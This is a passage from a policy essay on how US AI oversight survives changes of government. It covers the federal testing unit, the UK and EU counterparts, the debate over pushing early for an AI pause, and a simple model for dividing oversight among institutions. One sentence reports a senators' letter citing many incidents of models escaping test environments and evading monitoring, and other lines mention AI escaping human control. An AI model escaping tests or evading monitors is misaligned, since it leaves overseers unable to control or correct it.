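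Demand from the new administration probably mattered more. On the day Trump took office, DeepSeek released a model that alarmed American officials, and the administration wanted to know how good Chinese models were and whether they were safe to use. The safety institute's staff could answer both questions with much the same methods they had used on American models. In 2026 Republicans were still defending the unit on these grounds. In a letter included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, praises the unit's research on security flaws in DeepSeek's models and asks the White House to let it publish. Forecasting in Central Europe after 1989 also recovered fastest where somebody in power had a use for it.

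This depended on having people who could do the work. Two sources told Transformer that the unit had continued its testing and research since the Biden years, and many people in the field think it has some of the best technical staff in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, joined in 2024 and was still there in July 2026. If NIST had carried out the dismissals it planned in February 2025, officials would have had to hire new testers before they could evaluate DeepSeek, and researchers can usually earn far more at AI companies.

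The companies also kept cooperating. Their agreements with the institute didn't depend on Biden's order, so revoking it didn't end them. OpenAI has since asked policymakers for more money and support for the unit. A developer may value government testers who know things about weapons and hacking that its own staff don't, and may prefer a friendly federal tester to a collection of state regulators. But the industry's support has limits. Executives helped shorten the review period in the June order from 90 days to 30, and companies can leave the scheme whenever they like. Their cooperation is a reason to expect voluntary testing to survive a reversal, but it gives little reason to expect that compulsory duties would.

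A simpler explanation for much of this is that Biden's regime had annoyed relatively few people. It hadn't banned or delayed any model, most voters had never heard of the institute, and the reporting duty affected only a handful of companies. Opponents could satisfy their supporters by revoking the order. So the American case is decent evidence that quiet technical work can outlast a party's promise to repeal the policy around it, but poor evidence of how a regime would fare if it had kept popular products off the market.

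### Was the government short of capacity?

Some critics argue that the administration's earlier cuts left it unprepared when it changed its mind. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the June order a course correction that "can't undo the years wasted on dismantling" important parts of the country's cyber defences. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told CIO Dive that the "cuts the administration made to cybersecurity agencies are coming home to roost." He objected to a provision putting the Treasury, whose main expertise is neither AI nor cybersecurity, in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI. The natural choice was CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which had lost roughly a third of its staff since Trump's return.

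Both criticisms are about cybersecurity agencies, not the testing unit. The unit's basic budget is $10 million a year, the same as under Biden, plus a $10 million loan from a government technology fund spread over two years. The unit was small from the beginning, so the reversal only partly explains its lack of capacity. Turnover has probably done more damage than budget cuts. The Associated Press reports that the unit has lost staff as well as two directors.

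The UK institute's work gives some idea of what a larger CAISI could have done. Transformer calculates that the UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, counting the loan, and more than three times its staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. Limits on what the American testers were allowed to disclose could explain part of the difference.

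Members of both parties now want the unit to have more capacity. In June a House committee approved a bill to establish it in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. In October Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Mike Rounds wrote a letter asking for a sufficient budget, more expertise and independent testing at CAISSI and the national laboratories, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They cited tens of thousands of incidents, still under examination, in which models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or behaved unexpectedly in other ways.

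### Britain and the European Union

Britain is the closest comparison, because its institute had the same original name, dates from the same month and also went through a change of government. The Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Labour kept it after winning power in July 2024. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He announced that it would concentrate on serious dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study the criminal use of AI.

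Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names within four months of each other and moved towards national security. The British one has kept publishing, has far more money than the other, and has close links to the prime minister's office, where its chief technology officer also works as an adviser. This suggests that a change of name does little harm in itself. The British institute had no founding statute to protect it either, but both main parties supported it and neither had ever promised to abolish it. The absence of a reversal also fits Greasley and Hanretty's finding that British governments didn't single out bodies their opponents had created.

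The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and proposed softening it in November 2025, both times under Ursula von der Leyen. But by then the European Parliament had moved to the right at the 2024 elections, companies were complaining about the cost of the rules, and the technical standards they needed in order to comply were late. The Trump administration was also attacking European regulation of American technology companies.

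Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the revision in May 2026. It postpones the duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Similar duties for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, move from August 2027 to August 2028. But the revision also tightens the rules by banning AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent.

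The rules for the most capable general-purpose models kept their original timetable, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce them in August 2026. The act had separate chapters and starting dates for its most expensive part and for the oversight of frontier models, so opponents could reduce the first without touching the second. The act's legal form also mattered, because Trump needed one signature to end the reporting duty in the United States, whereas the Europeans needed a formal proposal, votes and months of negotiation to postpone the high-risk duties. The comparison is limited because those duties had never applied, so nobody lost a working function, and we don't yet know whether governments will postpone them again.

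### A reversal in the other direction?

Trump's position has changed repeatedly since the summer. On 14 September he dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two weeks later he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and in early October he announced the Super Intelligence Force to deal with the subject. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

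In his latest remark, on 4 December, he explained why he prefers "super" to "artificial" and added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and calls for a little care (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). These statements show that federal oversight currently depends on the views of one person, who has moved in both directions within weeks. It would be unwise to read a policy into any of the statements.

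Congress will have more influence from January 2027. Democrats won both the House and the Senate by wide margins on 3 November 2026, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to another Transformer article, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well, the industry's groups did poorly, and strong legislation is much more likely than before.

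Trump can veto such legislation until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The new majority could act sooner through its committees. The senior minority member of a committee usually becomes its chair when control changes, which would put Cantwell in charge of the Senate Commerce Committee. Khanna could lead the House's China committee if the House renews it. Both have already asked the administration about the testing unit, and as chairs they could demand the unit's unpublished assessments. The appropriations committees could also raise the unit's budget in a spending bill that Trump would find awkward to veto.

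A Democratic expansion might restore the compulsory reports that ended in 2025, but it could also make the regime look partisan again. Republicans such as Budd and Rounds, who valued the unit for their own reasons, have done much to help it survive since then. If Democrats give it power to punish American companies, or use its findings mainly to attack the president, those Republicans would have less reason to defend it after the next change of power.

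## What could discredit an AI safety regime, and should advocates hold back?

Federal AI oversight in the United States survived its first political reversal partly because few voters had noticed it. People would notice a stricter regime, and it could lose their trust in several ways. It might impose costs with no visible benefit, rest on warnings that don't come true, or become identified with one party or movement. Companies or officials might drop the promises it depends on, or it might fail to prevent a disaster. People who take the dangers of AI seriously have long disagreed about whether to push for strict rules early, and the answer depends partly on how likely these failures are. Some think an early push would use up support that safety work will need later, while others think waiting is more dangerous.

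### Costs without visible benefits

Rules against a future danger impose burdens long before they bring benefits. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, points out that companies notice new paperwork at once, but a rule aimed at systems that don't exist yet is unlikely to improve anyone's life in the near term. If the rule works, its main benefit is that a disaster doesn't happen, which is also what people would see if there had never been any danger.

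When disasters are rare, an AI safety regime gains credit slowly but loses it quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an effective regime would halve the yearly chance of an AI disaster from 10% to 5%. The chance of five years without a disaster would be 0.95^5, or 77%, with that regime and 0.9^5, or 59%, with a useless one. Someone who began 50% confident that the regime works should be only 57% confident after those five years (0.77 ÷ (0.77 + 0.59)). Reaching 95% would take about 55 years without a disaster. A disaster in the first year would cut confidence from 50% to 33%, and getting back to 50% would then take about 13 years without another.

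Something like this happened with the year 2000 computer problem. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Many people concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger. They could point to countries such as Italy, which had prepared much less and also had few failures, though some of these probably benefited from software that foreign suppliers had already fixed. Comparing countries would reveal even less about the effect of AI safeguards, because developers usually release the same model with the same safeguards in many countries at once.

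*Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (Leicht, 2025) contrasts AI with road safety. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and use the count to decide when to move on from seat belts to car design or speed limits, but a fall in the risk of extinction is "not visible anywhere in the world". Testers can partly overcome this problem by recording the flaws they find before a model's release, as the UK institute has done, but nobody knows whether an attacker would have found the same flaws.

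At present a regime is fairly unlikely to be discredited in this way, because hardly any AI rule burdens ordinary people much. The American order that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline lasted 18 days. A long pause in AI development would burden them more. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht expects that it would crash the AI market, but Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* gives the bill virtually no chance of becoming law.

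### Warnings that come too early

To justify strict rules on future AI systems, advocates have to describe what those systems might do. They usually add caveats, but Leicht argues in a 2024 essay that politicians remember the dire scenarios and forget the caveats. When the scenarios don't happen, politicians may stop believing newer and better-supported warnings. His example is the fear that AI would help people create pathogens. Some decision-makers came to see this as much more urgent than the evidence later justified, and Leicht thinks advocates who had stressed it lost credibility, though he doesn't measure how much.

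The evidence soon favoured the advocates again. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with limited training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later. The same essay listed other technologies that didn't exist yet, including models that could assist large cyberattacks and systems that could escape their users. By the summer of 2026, Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face had borne out both warnings, which were less than two years early.

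Specific demands look worse in hindsight than general warnings. In 2023 some campaigners wanted developers to stop at the level of GPT-4, and companies have since released far stronger models without a catastrophe. Most of these campaigners had said only that nobody could rule out a catastrophe, but opponents can easily treat that as a failed prediction.

Some prominent warning seems quite likely to prove wrong, but that alone seems much less likely to discredit oversight. Research on storm warnings suggests that people often forgive false alarms. A testing body is also less exposed to this risk than a campaign group, because it mostly reports what current models can do.

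### One party or one movement

According to Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, politicians already saw AI safety as Biden-era tech regulation by February 2025. They could also look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks that the governor vetoed in 2024. Leicht thought safety policy was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation" but not important enough to Democrats for them to enact it when they won.

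Advocates had gained this reputation partly through their allies. In Europe, Leicht writes, they mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, but when the whole act seemed likely to fail, they sided with a broad coalition that wanted many other things. Opponents could then blame them for everything the coalition wanted. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which let critics portray the bill as a way for workers to slow down a competitor. The bill's opponents also got to know each other, and Leicht expected them to be more effective next time.

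In California, the opposition was not effective enough to prevent a new law. The state passed SB 53 a year after the veto, though it was milder and relied mostly on disclosure. That fits Leicht's advice to ask for less better than it fits his prediction about the opposition. Republican senators have also since defended the federal testing unit, which is unexpected given Leicht's account of 2025.

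Ordinary voters may be slow to take sides. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* describes experiments in several countries that presented people with competing political narratives about AI and jobs. The narratives changed which policies people preferred, but they also made people less willing to take part in political campaigns and reduced support for the more extreme petitions. Fears about catastrophe might affect people differently, and a determined group of politicians can abolish an oversight body without much help from voters.

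A regime could also become identified with a company or a movement. A researcher who helped write an early proposal for companies' safety policies complains in *Have we already lost?* (2026) that some members of the Trump administration saw all of AI safety as Anthropic's attempt to capture regulation. Alexander replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. He adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but a company that believes its own warnings can still lobby for rules that suit it.

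Becoming identified with one side is the best-documented way for a regime to be discredited. It has already contributed to one reversal and could easily contribute to another.

### Promises that companies and officials drop

Much of the current American regime rests on promises. The best known are responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits to test its models for dangerous abilities and to stop if its safeguards aren't good enough. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

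Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It later wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers verifiably did too. This may well be the better policy, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the original promise, so critics can fairly ask what had changed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was harsher, saying in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

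The dispute grew in November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself, after warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

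People who usually oppose each other signed it, including Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned of extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The charge about lobbying may help explain this. An accelerationist can read "self-serving regulation" as rules that would hurt Anthropic's competitors, but *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. People who distrust regulation and people who want more of it could therefore both object to the company's lobbying. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as losing allies who helped to make it.

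Other AI companies have gone back on their word, as Anthropic has. *Have we already lost?* finds most other companies' policies weaker than Anthropic's and calls it plausible that xAI has already violated its own policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Brookings notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for regulation in 2023 but told it in May 2025 that none was needed. Officials also disappoint people who rely on them, as the White House did when it finished its framework for testing models and kept it secret.

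Companies will therefore almost certainly break more promises. This will most likely discredit voluntary schemes and strengthen the case for law, but it could harm oversight more widely if people came to see every safety rule as company marketing. A regime that consists mostly of pledges is especially vulnerable to that suspicion.

### A disaster that oversight fails to prevent

The incidents of 2026 mostly produced calls for more oversight. After the Hugging Face attack, *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* judged that a pause or slowdown in AI research had become fairly likely. In an April 2025 interview, *The political economy of AI*, Leicht predicted that Democrats would blame a serious accident on the Trump administration's light touch, and that policy would then become very restrictive. Similarly, when nuclear regulators fell after accusations of laxity, legislators replaced them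 and continued the oversight.

A serious incident is thus quite likely to discredit a particular body, but less likely to end testing or reporting. The worst case for the testers would be a disaster caused by a model they had publicly passed. People might then decide that testing doesn't work, especially if the testers had never explained how much a test can miss.

A disaster could also harm oversight more slowly by prompting hasty rules. After a few years without another disaster, those rules might seem to impose costs with no benefit. Leicht raises the bleaker possibility that the first large accident might be a catastrophe, after which few political institutions may be left to learn from it.

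### The case for holding back

Leicht's case for restraint is that safety advocates pushed for binding rules too early. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave them unusual access to politicians, which they used to seek these rules before most of the dangers had appeared. By late 2024, he thought, they had acquired organised opponents and lost some credibility without getting rules strong enough to matter. He would have preferred them to spend that period building up government testing institutes, which had met little resistance and could give trusted advice once the dangers became concrete. But he accepts that his argument is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, with no smaller accidents as warnings.

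In 2026 Leicht applied the same reasoning to a pause. The idea appealed to the populist left and right, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and moderates distrust proposals that start at both extremes. Two Democratic senators, Mark Warner and John Fetterman, attacked the data-centre bill within hours, using phrases such as "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht expects other moderates to condemn the pause as an easy way to show they aren't against technology, which could also draw opposition to more modest safety proposals. In another essay he argues that the public will associate quiet policy experts with the worst excesses of a protest movement, particularly if the same donors fund both. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes him calling the pursuit of public attention "a volatility-raising play".

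This argument is mainly about a campaign that fails. It has much less bearing on the fear that governments might impose a pause, see no disaster and lose public support for any further safety work.

Leicht's other objections to a pause would apply even if nobody resented it. He argues that if only the United States paused, computing power, money and researchers would eventually move to countries with less democratic control. A treaty could prevent this, but politicians would probably pass the popular domestic pause before an election and leave the treaty for later. He also likes that several private companies in democracies now lead the field, and doesn't want to risk changing that.

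An older version of the case, *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023), mentions backlash only in passing. It was written when GPT-4 was among the most capable models in the world, and most of it is technical. It argues that researchers who could study only GPT-4 or weaker models would learn little about making stronger ones safe. It also warns that hardware would keep improving during a pause, so lifting the pause all at once would cause a dangerous jump in what AI can do. If the computing power available for a given price doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in a decade. Belrose expected research to move underground or abroad, and feared that a world government strong enough to prevent this could become a permanent tyranny.

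Among many other likely consequences of a pause, Belrose expected the question of when to lift it to become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research. That could equally produce a backlash or a pause that nobody manages to end.

### The case for acting early

Advocates of pausing as soon as possible doubt that political support is a fixed stock that runs down with use. They think many people dislike AI but assume nobody can stop it, so a successful pause would show them that governments can. It would also leave behind monitoring equipment, trained officials and agreements between countries, which would make a second pause easier.

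They also think waiting is riskier than it looks. A pause needs public support, technical plans and international negotiations, which together could take years. Nobody knows how to recognise the last safe moment, and models improve so fast that testers may learn how dangerous one is only after its developer has built a stronger one. *We're not ready*, an earlier post, expresses the hope that even a weakly enforced moratorium could help by signalling to other countries that the threat is serious, though its author has "very low confidence" in this. The post treats a pause by executive order, which the next party in power would probably overturn, as a separate and weaker case.

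Mild rules may also be no safer politically than strict ones. Darrell West, writing for Brookings, sees a cycle in the history of cars, television and the internet. Promoters praise a new technology, problems accumulate, the public demands action, and politicians who dismissed the problems lose credibility. West doesn't discuss what happens to weak rules already in force. But if he is right, the first disaster would probably discredit those rules along with the politicians who called them sufficient.

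The evidence is mixed on whether using a measure builds support for it. After COVID-19, many American states limited the emergency powers that officials had just used, so using a measure can make it harder to repeat. Supporters of a pause answer that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, whereas most people would hardly notice a halt in AI research. That is plausible if the halt only stopped the training of new models, but not if it took existing products away or crashed the stock market, as Leicht expects the data-centre bill would.

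Germany's treatment of nuclear power points the other way. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident began, the government ordered a three-month moratorium that took its oldest reactors offline, and that summer parliament voted to close all the country's reactors by 2022. The temporary measure became permanent without losing its support. But nuclear power had been unpopular in Germany for decades, and an earlier government had planned to phase it out. Opponents of an AI pause can also cite the case as a reason to fear that a pause would never end.

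### Which facts would settle it?

The two sides often want similar outcomes and disagree about how the world works.

| Question | People who would hold back tend to assume | People who would act early tend to assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will smaller accidents come before a catastrophe? | Probably | Perhaps not, or too late to help |
| How fast could governments stop AI development? | Fast enough once the danger is clear | Only after years of preparation |
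| What does an early restriction do to later support? | Uses it up | Builds it |
| Would the rules that pass resemble the ones advocates want? | No, and a flawed pause is worse than none | Closely enough to be worth having |

The record on accidents in 2026 so far supports the case for holding back. Several alarming incidents came before any catastrophe, and governments responded to them. That doesn't show that the next model will also cause an alarming incident before it does serious harm.

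The June order against Fable and Mythos worked almost immediately, which suggests that governments need less preparation than supporters of an early pause believe. But the order only restricted who could use finished models. Anthropic could still develop new ones, and stopping development in several countries would require inspections and agreements that don't exist. A ban on release alone could make matters worse, because outsiders would see less of what companies were building.

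No experiment has tested how an early AI restriction affects later support. The closest evidence, from vaccination, suggests that compulsion makes some people resentful and that timing matters a great deal. Those measures affected people's bodies and jobs, so the evidence may exaggerate the reaction to rules for a few companies. On whether flawed rules are worth having, Leicht's doubts about the anti-AI coalition look well founded. Transformer likewise calls safety advocates a "very junior partner" in the coalition, behind environmental and labour groups with other priorities.

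The dispute is mostly about pauses and other strict limits. Leicht himself wants governments to introduce safety reporting and whistleblower protection now, then build a market for independent assessors, and then regulate whatever problems the assessors find. So his argument gives no reason to delay testing or incident reporting. The case for holding back is strongest for expensive restrictions whose benefits nobody could demonstrate, and it weakens as the chance of a sudden catastrophe rises. A restriction that takes effect only when tests find a specified danger might satisfy some people on both sides, because governments could prepare it early and most of its costs would come only if the danger appeared.

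## How should AI oversight be divided among institutions?

A restriction that takes effect only when tests find a danger is useless if nobody is running the tests. A government could guard against this by giving testing to a body that opponents have little reason to close, having several bodies do it, or making it quick to restart. Each approach has drawbacks, and a simple model helps compare the three.

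### How much of the time would a function exist?

Suppose that governments end a function at a rate of h per year while it exists, and that rebuilding it takes r years on average. The function then lasts 1/h years on average, and a full cycle of working, ending and returning takes 1/h + r years. Over the long run, it exists for this share of the time:

(1/h) ÷ (1/h + r) = 1/(1 + hr)

The numbers below are invented. Let r be five years and h be 0.08, which is about twice the average abolition rate of US agencies and close to the rate for British public bodies. The function then exists 71% of the time (1/1.4). The table compares this with some improvements. Its last column gives the average over the first five years for a function that exists at the start, assuming that the yearly chance of its return is also constant.

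| Arrangement | Long run | First five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One provider, h = 0.08, r = 5 | 71% | 87% |
| One provider, h cut to 0.02 | 91% | 96% |
| One provider, r cut to 1 | 93% | 94% |
| Two independent providers, h = 0.08, r = 5 | 92% | 98% |

Only the product of h and r matters in the long run, so halving the risk of losing a function helps as much as halving the time it takes to return. Over five years, preventing the loss helps slightly more because the function is already in place. AI is changing so fast that the next five years may matter more than the long run.

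The figure for two providers depends heavily on how independent they are. If each is missing 29% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are missing only about 8% of the time, so at least one works about 92% of the time. If the same election always removes both and they return together, the second adds nothing, and at least one works only 71% of the time. If half of the losses hit both providers at once and the other half hit one alone, at least one works about 88% of the time, provided each can return separately.

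The model treats a function as either working or gone, so it would count a tester whom everybody ignores as a complete success.

### Measuring and enforcing in separate bodies

A body that both tests AI models and orders their withdrawal could lose its testing work because of a backlash against its orders. If the combined body faced an 8% risk of being shut down each year, and a testing-only body faced 2%, separating the two would raise the share of time that testing is in operation from 71% to 91%. Airline safety was protected in this way when Congress deregulated fares, because a separate agency regulated safety.

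Members of Congress proposed both arrangements in the summer of 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, the draft would have given CAISI, as the US testing unit was then called, a statutory basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. It would also have made CAISI something like a regulator, moving it out of NIST, the standards agency, and having it handle incident reports and license "independent verification organizations", private bodies that check developers' precautions. But the draft gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release, as IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* points out.

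Seven weeks later the same sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which does include such a power but does not give it to CAISI. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers, write the detailed rules and receive incident reports. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wants CAISI to supply measurement methods that everyone respects and other officials to handle licensing and enforcement.

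CAISI would be safer in this position but would have less money, because the new bill left out the provisions that would have given it a statutory basis and $100 million. The sponsors had taken those provisions from an older bipartisan measure and put them in the same draft as a bitterly contested ban on some state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Putting a function in the same bill as a contested measure can therefore hurt it before it has a legal basis. King still thinks Congress should invest heavily in the unit, and a House committee approved a separate bill on it in June.

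A measuring body without powers may also be ignored. CAISI, for example, had hardly any influence over the June order against Anthropic's models. The model gives a rough idea of how much influence would be worth giving up for separation. On its invented numbers, separation raises the share of the time that testing is in operation from 71% to 91%. Separate testers would then do more good than testers in a combined body only if they kept at least 79% (1.1 ÷ 1.4) of the influence they would have had with powers of their own.

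A law can attach consequences to test results without letting the testers impose them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary decides what to do. Congress could give CAISSI, as the unit is now called, the same duty and require the secretary to answer in writing. It could also require developers to give testers access, which is now voluntary, and have the attorney general enforce that requirement.

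The bill's separation is incomplete, however. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, issue the suspension orders and run the department that contains CAISSI, so a new secretary who hated the orders could easily punish the testers as well. The under secretary would handle both incident reporting and licensing, although people who oppose licensing might still want the reports. A separate office for reports would be safer from their opposition, but it might receive fewer reports if it couldn't act on them, as happened to the health officer in Indiana.

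### Three states and two foreign governments

California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to publish safety frameworks, describe the models they release and report serious incidents. The table draws mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the three laws with the June draft.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | June House draft |
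| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Not enacted |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |
| Outside audits | None required | None required | Every year from 2028 | Every six months |

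If each of the three states' regimes worked 71% of the time and their failures were unrelated, at least one would work 98% of the time. The states are fairly independent of Washington, and California passed SB 53 in the first year of an administration that opposed such laws. They are less independent of each other, because Democrats govern all three and their laws share much of their text. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the three sets of transparency rules substantially identical, so a loophole in one is probably a loophole in all of them. He gives the example of xAI, which complied with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions in general terms.

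These laws also cover only some functions of AI oversight. None of them creates a state body that tests models, so if CAISSI closed, California could keep collecting incident reports but couldn't replace CAISSI's evaluations.

The UK's AI Security Institute is the closest thing to a second provider of testing. American voters can't remove it, but American developers can withhold new models from it, and for a time the US government asked them to. The European Union has more leverage over developers, because its AI Act requires companies that sell there to cooperate with its AI Office. Neither is fully independent of American politics as long as the leading developers are American. Models that anyone can download are an exception, because university researchers in any country can test them without permission. Testing of open Chinese models would therefore be much harder to stop than testing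 of closed American ones.

Duplication costs developers money, because after an incident they might have to send reports to three states and the EU, with different deadlines and definitions. The companies can afford the paperwork, but people who can test frontier models are scarce, and several bodies competing for them might all do worse work than one. In the model, if independent providers each work 71% of the time, the second adds 20 percentage points to the share of time when at least one is working, the third adds 6 and the fourth less than 2. Two or three providers under different governments would therefore capture most of the benefit, and fifty state regimes would add very little.

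### One federal regime?

Congress can pre-empt, or override, all the state laws at once. In the model, this is a single event that removes several providers.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium was unusual because it would have put almost nothing in place of those laws. Congress has typically replaced the state laws it pre-empted with a substantive federal rule, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and the Supreme Court has held that Congress can't keep states out of a field without a federal scheme that regulates private conduct.

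The June 2026 draft would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but it did offer a replacement. A document from Trahan's office described the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

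There is a serious case for a single federal regime. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, published a month after the midterm elections, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue that Congress must act decisively now, and that the states shouldn't control a technology central to national security and foreign relations. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation traces a similar view to the country's founding. The Constitution gave the national government powers over matters where conflicting state rules or a weak Congress could endanger the whole country, and the essay counts frontier AI among them. A state has no intelligence agencies and can't make a treaty with China, and a model released in California is available in Texas the same day.

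Bullock argues on practical grounds that if AI becomes dangerous within the next decade, the federal government will almost certainly have to do the most demanding regulatory work, because it has far more staff, expertise and money than any state. It can't acquire the necessary skills in a matter of months, he says, so it should start now. He points to Illinois, whose law requires audits to follow "generally accepted" standards but gives no agency explicit authority to define them. The Commerce Department could write detailed rules about auditors' conflicts of interest and the minimum quality of safety frameworks, to deal with companies like xAI that do the bare minimum.

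These are good reasons for Congress to build a federal regime, but most of them would still apply if the states kept their laws. Bullock himself judged the June draft harmful on balance because it pre-empted too much. The draft's phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no earlier pre-emption law, so nobody could be sure how courts would read it. A state law on chatbots might survive if it covered how companies offer them to the public, but perhaps not if it required changes in training. Bullock would have accepted Congress replacing the states' rules on catastrophic risk with equivalent federal ones if it pre-empted nothing else.

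Even an equal exchange would reduce the number of providers. If governments ended each of two independent regimes at a rate of 8% a year and rebuilding took five years, at least one would exist 92% of the time. A single regime would match that only if governments ended it at a rate of less than 2% a year. If Congress had passed the draft early in 2027, the three-year bar on state action would have lasted until early 2030, a year after the next president takes office. The states would therefore have been unable to act while a new administration was deciding what to do with the federal regime. Their laws could have taken effect again later, but any offices that had closed in the meantime would have needed new staff.

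Opposition to the June draft was broad. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called pre-emption a "non-starter". More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to King.

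The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but leave them free to regulate how people use AI. Trahan's summary lists the three state laws as the provision's targets, so the word "new" does not appear to protect existing laws. The bill gives no date on which the restriction would end, so it could remove the states from the functions that matter most here for longer than the June draft would have. Bullock nevertheless called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", which makes sense if one cares more about the quality of a regime than about having a backup.

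Under the bill, state attorneys general who opt in would receive incident reports and audit findings, and could sue developers for violations. Copies of the information would therefore exist outside Washington, and states could enforce the law if the federal government neglected it. Repeal would end their power to sue, because that power would come from the federal statute.

Congress could keep the states as a backup by setting a federal minimum that they may exceed. Weinberg favours this in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, partly because independent regulators come up with different ideas. Developers would still have some duplicate paperwork. A compromise would be to make pre-emption conditional, so that state laws apply again as soon as the federal government stops doing the equivalent work, for example by leaving the under secretary's post empty or licensing no verifiers.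 Developers would normally deal with one regime, but would face several if a president let it lapse.

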